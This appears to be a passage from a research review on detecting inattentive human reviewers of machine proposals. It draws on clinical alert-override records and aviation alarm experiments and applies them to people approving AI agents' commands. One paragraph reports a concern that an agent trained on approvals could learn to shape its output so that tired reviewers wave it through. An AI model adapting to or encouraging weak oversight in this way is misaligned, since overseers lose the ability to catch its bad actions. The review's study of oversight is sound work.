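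A hospital that tracked only dwell time would have concluded that the students were fatigued, although their accuracy had not measurably dropped. The students knew little medicine, so extra seconds may have helped them less than they would help a doctor, and one session can't reproduce years of exposure to alerts. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat speed as a measure of carelessness. Baysari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people responded faster to better-designed alerts, so response times can also fall because the alerts have improved.

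### Rates at each level of load

To see whether workload matters, researchers group the answers by load and calculate the override rate for each group. They may measure load by alerts per hour, patients seen that day, or position in the session, such as prompts 1 to 20 and 21 to 40. Ancker and colleagues did this with separate measures of workload, complexity and repetition.

The proposals usually change along with the load. A coding agent may read files early in a session and change them later, and a busy day in a clinic may bring sicker patients. Data on late prompts also come only from long sessions. A developer who gets tired and stops at prompt 30 isn't counted in the rejection rate at prompt 80, so the people still answering there may be unusually patient. Comparing each person's early and late answers within long sessions removes some of this bias, but only an experiment can shuffle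 the proposals so that their content doesn't depend on when they appear.

Even a clean comparison requires both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate at each level of load. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones in quiet hours, which gives a rejection a likelihood ratio of 16, and the catch rate drops to 60% in busy hours. The ratio rises to 60 if the false-rejection rate drops to 1%, but falls to 12 if that rate stays at 5% and to 3 if it climbs to 20%. A false-rejection rate averaged over the day wouldn't distinguish these cases.

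Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure also loses information. The students in the experiment were 4.5 times more likely to answer correctly when an alert called for an override than when it called for cancelling the order. If that figure is an odds ratio and half of the ten alerts were relevant, as the design implies, the students overrode roughly 95% of the irrelevant alerts and 19% of the relevant ones. The likelihood ratio of an override was then about 5, which can't be calculated from the overall accuracy of 88% alone.

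Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. This is better than a raw override rate because it takes into account whether the responses were appropriate. They have not yet tested the measure, and it requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital that has run its alerts for ten years no longer has. Because the fall must be sustained, the measure suits desensitization better than overload, which may last only an afternoon.

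They also suggest comparing types of alert. Fatigue is a more likely explanation if doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, regardless of relevance, than if they override some types much more than others. The comparison works only if the types differ in relevance, since an attentive doctor would also override equally poor alerts equally often.

### Stated reasons and requests for information

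When doctors override an alert, many record systems prompt them for a reason, usually from a menu. Analysts count how often doctors pick each reason. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports 177 distinct reasons on offer for drug-interaction alerts across 10 clinical sites. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many were claims that the alert was inaccurate, and many were promises of a later action, such as lowering the dose or ordering a monitoring test.

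A stated reason can distinguish "this alert is wrong" from "I will deal with it", which count the same in the override rate. If a doctor promises a test, reviewers can check the record for it later. But a menu of reasons is one more prompt, and a doctor in a hurry can pick the first item as automatically as they dismissed the alert. If the menu contains only irrelevant options, even a careful doctor has to give a false reason.

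A person who isn't paying attention may still reject a proposal, but is less likely to look for more information about it. Audit logs record which files or screens a person opened, so researchers can calculate the share of proposals that the person looked into before or just after answering. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* applied this method to 616 non-interruptive alerts in primary care physicians' inboxes. The physicians went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 34% of cases. They did so more often when the alert recommended a test (47%) or a medication (55%) than when it only gave information (28%).

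A physician who doesn't open the record may remember the patient well. People can also look and still miss defects, as *Looks Fine to Me* shows. The measure is therefore better at detecting people who have stopped checking than at confirming that the others check well.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can go back over past proposals and judge which were bad. Hospitals do this when they ask experts to rate whether overrides were appropriate. The second reviewer has to examine approvals as well as rejections to get both rates.

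If a second reviewer checked all 30 rejections for the poor agent in the table above and a random 100 of its 970 approvals, they would find 24 bad commands among the rejections and about 18 in the sample. That implies about 175 bad commands among all 970 approvals, which gives a catch rate of 24 ÷ 199, or 12%. For the excellent agent, the same sample would probably contain no bad commands. The second reviewer would know that few bad commands were approved but could hardly estimate the catch rate, because that depends on finding the two bad commands among 970 approvals.

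The second reviewer also makes mistakes, and these matter most when bad proposals are rare. Suppose this reviewer wrongly calls 5% of the excellent agent's good commands bad. That adds 49 commands to the 20 that really are bad. The careful first reviewer rejected 18 of the 20 but hardly any of the 49, so the measured catch rate falls from 90% to about 27%. Some of the 49 may reflect a stricter view of acceptable risk rather than mistakes, like the disagreements among Turan's simulated reviewers. Having two people rate each proposal independently at least shows how large the problem is. They should not see the first reviewer's decision, because they may anchor on it.

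### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a proposal that a researcher knows is bad and places among ordinary ones. The software blocks it even if the person approves it. The share of seeded errors that the person rejects is an estimate of the catch rate. If the researcher chooses clear cases, no one needs to debate afterwards whether the proposals were bad.

Airport security has long used this method. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and supervisors see how many each screener finds. Anthropic has also used planted commands to test responses to approval prompts.

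To measure the false-rejection rate, the researcher should also plant proposals that have been checked and found to be good. Counting every ordinary proposal as good causes only a small error with the excellent agent. With the poor agent, it would give a false-rejection rate of 3% instead of 0.75%, because most of the ordinary proposals that the reviewer rejected were bad.

The main practical difficulty is the number of items. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

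n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Estimating a catch rate near 14%, close to the inattentive reviewer's 12%, to within 5 percentage points takes about 185 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.0025). Estimating a catch rate near 50% with the same margin takes about 384. An estimate from a small test is too imprecise to be of much use. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

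These numbers apply to each level of load separately. With 185 seeded errors in quiet hours and 185 in busy ones, the difference between the two catch rates is uncertain by about 7 points either way. If one prompt in 50 is a seeded error, reaching 185 takes 9,250 prompts, or over 90 working days for someone who answers 100 a day.

Spreading the seeded errors over many people is faster, but the formula assumes independent answers, and two answers from the same person tend to be alike. The standard correction multiplies n, the required number of errors, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are. With nine errors each and a ρ of 0.1, n rises from 185 to 333, so the test needs 37 people instead of 21. The result describes the group and doesn't show which people have stopped paying attention.

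Seeded errors may also be unlike real ones. Researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to recognise, whereas the real danger may be a setup script that looks routine. Planting errors also raises the share of bad proposals, which may make reviewers more watchful. Reviewers who learn what the planted errors look like can also catch only those.

### What researchers propose for agents

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that a person overseeing an AI agent may have stopped reviewing properly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an overlapping set of tests for banks. The table shows which of these measures researchers or employers have already used on people, mostly in other settings.

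| Measure | Proposed by | Use on people so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review gets faster while approvals stay constant, or takes no longer when the agent's work gets more complex | Mitchell and colleagues; Hsu and colleagues use approval time generally | Response times in hospitals and in experiments |
| The person disagrees with or edits proposals less often | Both | Override rates of clinicians |
| The person stops asking for information when the stakes rise | Mitchell and colleagues | New as a sign of fatigue, though audit logs have recorded physicians looking up patients |
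| The person misses planted errors | Both | Baggage screening and approval prompts |
| The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the person tires | Mitchell and colleagues | New and untested |
| A later review finds poor decisions | Both | Expert review of medical overrides |

Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent trained on approvals could learn to write in whatever way tired people accept, so they want to track shifts in its style alongside signs of the person's fatigue. If the two changed together, the agent might be adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it, though a long session could also change both for unrelated reasons.

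Hsu and colleagues sort a bank's agents into tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent configured to ask for approval still counts as T3 if the logs consistently show reflexive acceptance. The evidence includes approval time, the rates of editing and rejection, whether the prompt displays the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of sampled reviews. Hsu and colleagues add "habituation testing", in which the bank plants harmless but materially wrong proposals and intercepts them before they take effect.

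Basing the classification on behavior is clearly better than trusting the settings. But a careful reviewer working with an excellent agent also edits and rejects few proposals, so a bank that relied on those rates could demote its best deployment. The planted proposals and sampled reviews could distinguish careful reviewers from complacent ones. Hsu and colleagues report no trials of the scheme and set no thresholds, which they say need validation in the field. They also leave open whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

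### Missing people, targets and surveillance

All of these measures leave out people who turn the prompts off. Suppose 100 developers each see the same number of prompts, and 60 of them reject 5% of commands while the other 40 reject 1%. The overall rejection rate is 3.4%. If the 40 switch to a mode that allows every command without a prompt, the rate rises to 5%, although nobody has become more careful and 40 people have stopped reviewing. Anyone who reports a rejection rate should therefore also report how many people and actions it leaves out.

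A measure can also stop working once people are judged by it. This is Goodhart's law, which Mitchell and colleagues raise about their own proposals. People can meet an employer's minimum review time by waiting before they click. They can meet a minimum rejection rate by rejecting good commands, which lowers the likelihood ratio of every rejection in the log. Seeded errors are harder to game, provided they vary and resemble real errors.

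Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Hsu and colleagues call for labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. Besides the ethical reason for this restraint, there is a statistical one, because a handful of missed errors is far too few to show whether an employee was inattentive or just unlucky.

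## Laboratory experiments on workload and false alarms

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which alarms are false, so nobody has to work out afterwards which proposals were bad. The experimenter can also assign people to a heavy or a light workload, which would be hard to do with doctors on a ward. Much of this research comes from aviation psychology and predates AI agents. Most participants were students, who did simulated flying or monitoring tasks in which the experimenters deliberately included false alarms.

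### Compliance and reliance

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) starts from Meyer's (2001) distinction between compliance and reliance. A compliant pilot drops other tasks and attends to the problem when an alarm sounds. A reliant pilot assumes that nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent and doesn't check the gauges. Complying with an alarm therefore means accepting a proposal, and ignoring it means rejecting one. Reliance happens when the system proposes nothing, so a log of answers doesn't record it. For example, doctors who no longer check for drug interactions because they presume an alert would appear are relying on the alert system, even if they override most of its alerts.

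If compliance and reliance are distinct, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed problems should reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with the help of an alarm. They handled system failures worse when the alarm was prone to false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it was prone to misses.

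Wickens and colleagues also varied workload. Each of their 39 student pilots flew a drone through nine stretches of a mission, with ten system failures along the way. Some failures occurred while the pilot was only steering (low workload) and others while the pilot was inspecting a target through the camera (high workload). Pilots had 30 seconds to report each failure. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses.

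| Alarm | Failures detected, low workload | Failures detected, high workload | Response time, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 58% | 14.8 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 42% | 23.3 s |

Under high workload, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alarm at all. This happened only when high workload and false alarms were combined. Pilots with the same system caught every failure when they were only steering, and so did busy pilots with a perfect alarm.

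When the pilots were busy, their failure to respond to an alarm was only weak evidence that it was false. They failed to report 58% of real failures. Wickens and colleagues don't give the pilots' responses to the false alarms, but even if the pilots ignored every one, the likelihood ratio of an ignored alarm would be only 1 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.7. It could be slightly higher, because the alarm didn't sound for one of the failures, so pilots who didn't report that failure weren't ignoring an alarm. At low workload, the pilots reported every real failure, so any alarm they ignored was false. With about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, the percentages are rough, but the difference between the workloads is large.

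Eye tracking showed that the busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4 to 4.5 seconds in the other two alarm groups. Once they had looked, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with a perfect alarm, apparently because they were confirming that the failure was real. Pilots may therefore have missed some failures because they put off checking for too long, not because they had decided that the alarm was false.

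### Rejecting false alarms when there is time to check

People can reject false alarms quite accurately if they have the time and the information. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a real failure. For one group, the alarm sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one.

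These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so their catch rate was 65% and their false-rejection rate was 7%. This gives a rejection a likelihood ratio of about 9. About 88% of the alarms they rejected were false, compared with 44% of all alarms. But the students had at least 18 seconds to read the gauge after each alarm, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. Few doctors or developers get that much time or feedback after every decision.

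The false alarms still hurt performance. The students' d′ for detecting failures was 2.0, compared with 3.0 for students who had no alarm. They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. False alarms reduced their reliance as well as their compliance, so the two are not independent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole system. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose alarm missed 32 of 40 failures checked the gauge themselves and found 95% of the missed ones. When the alarm did sound, they responded as fast as the perfect-alarm group.

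Ignoring a poor alarm can also be a sensible use of attention. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less with a cockpit traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, and their performance on the simulated flying task improved.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to true alarms after many false ones. With agent proposals, the false-rejection rate rises because seeing bad proposals makes people more likely to reject good ones. Overriding more alerts because more of them are bad is not a cry-wolf effect, since an attentive person would do the same. The busy drone pilots seem to show a cry-wolf effect clearly.

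Air traffic controllers apparently don't become less responsive to alerts when more of them are false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five American facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% of them were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

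Watching the traffic is the controllers' main job, so many of them already knew what the alert was about. Monitoring the gauges was a side task for the drone pilots, and under high workload the alarm may have been their only prompt to look. This could explain the different results, although controllers also have far more training. The air-traffic data are observational and allow a comparison of only five facilities, so a small effect could easily go undetected. They do show that professionals don't necessarily ignore true alarms when nearly half of all alarms are false.

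The controllers' early responses also make a log harder to interpret. If a controller has already turned an aircraft, an alert about it needs no further action. In a log that showed only what happened after each alert, the controller would appear to have ignored it.

### Why detection declines during a long watch

People who watch for rare signals usually detect fewer as time passes, sometimes within five minutes of starting. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal, a loss of sensitivity, or more frequent lapses of attention could cause it.

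McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, fitted S-shaped response curves to the first and last blocks of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. They found evidence of a stricter response criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. A later commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, casts doubt on the loss of sensitivity. It reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found the first two changes but not the third. The commentary suggests that sensitivity may have fallen in McCarley and Yamani's task because participants had to remember a standard for comparison and their memory of it faded.

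An older view, described in *The vigilance decrement*, holds that people lose sensitivity when events come quickly and shift their criterion when events come slowly. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment with fast events, which should have favoured a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants saw 40 pairs of marks a minute, surrounded by visual noise, and had to report the occasional pair that was too far apart. Over time, they adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often, and guessed "yes" less often during lapses. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The experimenters also reanalysed an earlier study's data and attributed its apparent loss of sensitivity to a wrongly specified model.

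When someone monitors an agent's commands and approves by default, these three changes all lower the catch rate, but none makes a rejection less informative. A developer's few rejections at the end of a long session could then be at least as informative as those at the start, even though more bad commands get through. This doesn't apply to medical alerts, where the default is to dismiss.

Reading commands is also a different task from spotting gaps between marks. Gyles and colleagues describe the results for tasks with symbols as "wildly inconsistent". In one early experiment, people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and their detection rate fell over time. The rate rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, but later experimenters could not reproduce the rise. The decline in detection is therefore less certain for people who read commands than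 for people who watch a display.

### When bad proposals become rare

As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer bad proposals. Two lines of research lead to opposite predictions about how this affects their rejections.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

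Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's idea of a target can instead widen as targets become rare. In one of their seven studies, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board. They read 240 short research proposals, one at a time with no time limit, and pressed a key labelled "approve" or "reject" for each. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start. One such proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but was described as a remedy for it. For the other students, the share stayed at a third and their judgments did not change.

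Other people had rated the proposals beforehand and, on average, leaned towards allowing the ambiguous ones, so by their standard the extra rejections were false rejections. Levari and colleagues found the same widening when participants judged whether dots were blue and whether faces were threatening. With the dots, the widening persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue would become rarer, and even when they paid participants to be consistent.

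If developers react like these students, a software company could improve its agent and see almost no change in the rejection rate, because developers would start to refuse commands they used to allow. The two effects also change the weight of a rejection in opposite directions, since a rejection is stronger evidence when the criterion is stricter.

Lyu and colleagues found that feedback largely determines which effect appears. Their 51 online workers judged whether dots were blue, and after 200 trials the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. The workers then called fewer ambiguous dots blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more if they weren't. Sensitivity hardly changed either way. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice that they are answering "blue" less often, take this for a mistake of their own and correct for it. In their view,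 people with feedback see that most of their errors are now false positives and become stricter.

In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Feedback again produced the low-prevalence effect. But the concept widened only for people who started with the part without feedback. Those who had just finished the part with feedback kept their stricter criterion. Some training with feedback might therefore protect a reviewer for a while, although nobody tested how long.

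Developers and doctors get incomplete and one-sided feedback. A developer who approves a harmful command may find out when something breaks, but one who denies a harmless command usually never learns that it was harmless. If people become stricter about what they flag because they see their own false positives, most reviewers lack that feedback, and their concept of a bad proposal may widen. The inconvenience of stopping an agent would push them to narrow it. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown. They suggest adding cases with known answers to an expert's work and giving immediate feedback on those cases. Planting good and bad proposals would make this possible for an agent's reviewer.

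### Advice under time pressure

The alarm experiments concern warnings that interrupt other work. When a system instead recommends an answer to the task, time pressure more often makes people accept it. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants served simulated customers and could follow an algorithm's advice about what to recommend. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. The researchers varied how fast customers arrived and how good the algorithm was. Participants followed the advice more when customers came faster and when the algorithm was better.

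Participants with the worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none, so they evidently accepted some advice they should have rejected. Recommendations improved with the better algorithm. Following advice did not automatically save time, because people still deliberated over whether to take it. Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when load was high and the algorithm was good. Participants in that group increasingly defaulted to the advice in later periods.

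A growing tendency to accept could be a habit, or it could be justified. The study's earlier version, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), attributes the growing effect of load to experience, since people who serve more customers get more feedback about the algorithm. A person who has learned that the advice is good has a reason to stop checking it, but this becomes a problem if the advice later gets worse.

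*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. It measured how far each of 28 participants moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase. The measure doesn't show whether participants also became worse at telling good advice from bad, because it rises if they move closer to both.

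The results of *Raising the Stakes* (2025) suggest that this may be partly a shift in criterion. People who deliberated longer rejected more of both the AI's wrong advice and its correct advice. If less time has the opposite effect, hurried people would reject less of both, and their rejections could become either more or less informative. However, participants chose how long to think, so the cases they spent longest on may simply have been harder.

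Researchers increasingly treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) presents a measure of how much people rely on AI tools for coding. To test it, the researchers gave 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 four hours. They reasoned that a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, a higher score in that group would not be independent evidence that it does.

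There are exceptions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to change their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. Keeping the first answer may have been easier because changing one's mind takes effort. Fatigue without much work may also have a different effect from time pressure. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that people doing simulated surveillance with several drones depended less on the automation as time passed. Their accuracy also fell, especially when the automation was unreliable.

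Most of these results fit the idea that people under pressure tend towards whichever response is easiest. The easiest response for the busy drone pilot was to leave the alarm for later, while for someone with a queue of customers it was to take the algorithm's advice. The direction of the effect depends on the task, so it isn't safe to assume that people under load accept more for both approval prompts and medical alerts. Wohleber and colleagues' result fits less well, since using the automation was presumably easier than doing without it.

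### From students to professionals

Some of the effects also appear in trained people. Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which newly trained airport screeners and expert radiologists missed targets more often when they were rare. Fingerprint examiners also missed more rare targets when they had feedback, but without it their concept of a match became neither stricter nor wider. The widening that Levari and colleagues found in students may therefore be weaker in experts who have learned a fixed standard. The air traffic controllers responded steadily to true alerts, which similarly suggests that the cry-wolf effect is weaker when people have their own view of the situation.

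Bad or dangerous events are also far more common in these experiments than they usually are at work. Half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment contained a real failure, and a third of the initial research proposals in Levari and colleagues' study were unethical. A developer may see one bad command in a hundred, or fewer. Because people change their criterion as such events become rare, catch rates from these experiments are poor estimates of those in a hospital or a software company.

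Another difficulty is that online workers may well lapse more often than doctors, because someone paid $6 an hour to judge dots has less reason to pay attention than a doctor with a patient. Twelve of Lyu and colleagues' 51 participants gave noisy answers, sometimes calling even the bluest dots "not blue". The researchers could not tell whether these participants were careless or had an unusually strong low-prevalence effect. They kept them in the analysis, but the main result also held without them.

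The way workload and false alarms combine is probably the finding that transfers best to other settings. The drone experiment gives good reason to expect that false alarms do more harm when people are busy, even if the size of the effect is different in a clinic. We can learn much less about habit from such short experiments. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had 32 false alarms in 40 minutes, on equipment they had never used, whereas a doctor may have dismissed the same alert for years.

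## Hospital records of overridden alerts

Hospital software logs each alert with the time and the doctor's response, so its records cover years of exposure, which a laboratory session can't. These records are probably the largest collection of rejected machine advice in any field, and public money helped create it. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, tens of billions of dollars in US federal subsidies pushed health providers to adopt commercial record systems, although nobody had fixed the systems' main limitations.

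Unlike the experiments, the records come from ordinary work, in which no one assigned doctors at random to busy or quiet days.

### How often doctors override alerts

Papers on alert fatigue often repeat that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, so the studies behind it are more than twenty years old. Later figures mostly fall within it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 38%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found an override rate of 92% at one hospital. It also compares the rates in three early studies (58%, 88% and 95%) with those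 in three recent ones (91%, 94% and 96%).

Some override rates are much lower. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Those practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), doctors at a large Seoul hospital overrode 62% of 2.7 million alerts.

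These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The Seoul system shows its message under the line where the doctor is typing the order and doesn't require a response. Cha and colleagues therefore counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, even if the doctor never noticed the message. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a blood-pressure alert that required users to pick a reason. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides (88%) they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Such responses don't necessarily mean that the advice was wrong.

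Ancker and colleagues note that the 2006 review also found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. But hospitals differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a real effect. Ancker and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between clinicians who use the same software in the same organisation.

### Testing overload against desensitization

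The data came from a network of health centres in and around New York City and covered January 2010 to June 2013. The 112 clinicians, 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners, received 1.27 million reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders recommended routine care, such as a vaccine or a diabetes test, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies.

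If overload causes overrides, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If desensitization causes overrides, clinicians should accept a new reminder less often after its first months. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand for relevance, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones.

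The table shows how reminder acceptance varied with each measure when the others stayed the same. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders.

| Measure | Median clinician | Difference compared | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 100 more | 1% higher, not significant |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 1 more | 30% lower |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26% | 5 percentage points more | 10% lower |
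| Patients' average illness count | 0.3 | 1 more | 51% lower, narrowly not significant |
| Drug alerts per visit | 0.7 | 1 more | 91% higher |

These changes are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Simple overload doesn't easily explain the last row, where clinicians who saw more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients on many medicines explain this result.

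Part of the 30% drop may reflect limited time. If a clinician can act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, even if the clinician read every one and chose the most useful. This is still a kind of overload, but it would make the log only slightly harder to interpret. The rejected reminders would be less urgent than the accepted ones, though many would still be good advice.

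Ancker and colleagues provide good evidence that clinicians with more visits over a year don't override more alerts, but almost none about whether a given clinician overrides more when busy. They compared yearly totals between clinicians, not busy hours with quiet ones. The median of 1,357 visits a year is about six per working day, so many of these clinicians probably worked in the network only part of the time. A doctor who works only on Mondays and sees 25 patients each time has a low yearly total despite being busy at work. The records also contained nothing about interruptions or time pressure.

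#### Drug alerts and repeats

Clinicians accepted only about 0.3% of drug alerts overall, and the median clinician accepted none in a year, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Repeated alerts seemed to lower acceptance about as much as repeated reminders did, but with so few acceptances the result was not statistically significant. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, a larger difference than any that Ancker and colleagues found for workload.

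An override in this log is very weak evidence that the alert was bad. Suppose that only 10% of the drug alerts gave good advice and that every accepted alert was one of them. The clinicians would then have accepted 3% of the good alerts and overridden the other 97%, along with all of the bad ones. An override would be only 1.03 times as likely for a bad alert as for a good one. This calculation is the same whether the clinicians were overloaded, desensitized or convinced that the alerts were useless.

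Repeated alerts are another problem, because clinicians were more likely to override an alert if they had overridden it the first time. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians overrode repeated reminders 87.9% of the time if they had overridden the first one, and 51.9% of the time if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

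When a doctor overrides the same alert repeatedly for one patient, the later overrides therefore largely copy the first. Two independent rejections, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, would multiply the odds that a proposal is bad by 256. If the second only repeats the first, the odds rise just 16-fold. An analyst who counts ten such overrides as ten independent judgments against the alert overstates the evidence.

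#### New reminders

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization to new reminders by plotting monthly acceptance rates for 46 clinicians. Only six reminders had run long enough and reached enough people to be included. Acceptance of one, about flu vaccination for patients over 65, was highest at first and then declined, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

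This counts against the idea that each new reminder loses its effect through repetition, but it doesn't rule out desensitization to reminders in general. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 a year, and a new one presumably looked much like the old ones. A clinician who had learned to dismiss reminders in that format would dismiss new ones from the first day, so responses wouldn't start high and then decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy earlier exposure may have hidden such an effect.

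### Responses that fall over time and responses that don't

Ancker and colleagues cite *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) as evidence for desensitization. The study followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks while the record system alerted them to patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that the physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to between 30% and 40% at the end. The response rate fell by 2.7% every week according to Ancker and colleagues, but every two weeks according to Fierce Healthcare. Only the two-week period fits the result, since 18 falls of 2.7% would take the rate from 50% to 31%, whereas 36 would take it to 19%.

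The decline is real, but repetition is a doubtful explanation for it. Physicians received 907 alerts, about five each over eight months, far too few to compare with the pop-ups doctors see every day. They may instead have already approached their suitable patients. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* also reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert, which would make sense if doctors were still reading the alerts but had fewer new patients to refer.

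Acceptance of another alert stayed fairly steady for five years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of the warnings in 2020, as many as 66% in the years between, and 60% in 2024. They accepted 70% of the warnings for patients with the more severe form of the trait and 61% for those with the milder form, so at least some clinicians were apparently paying attention to what the warnings said.

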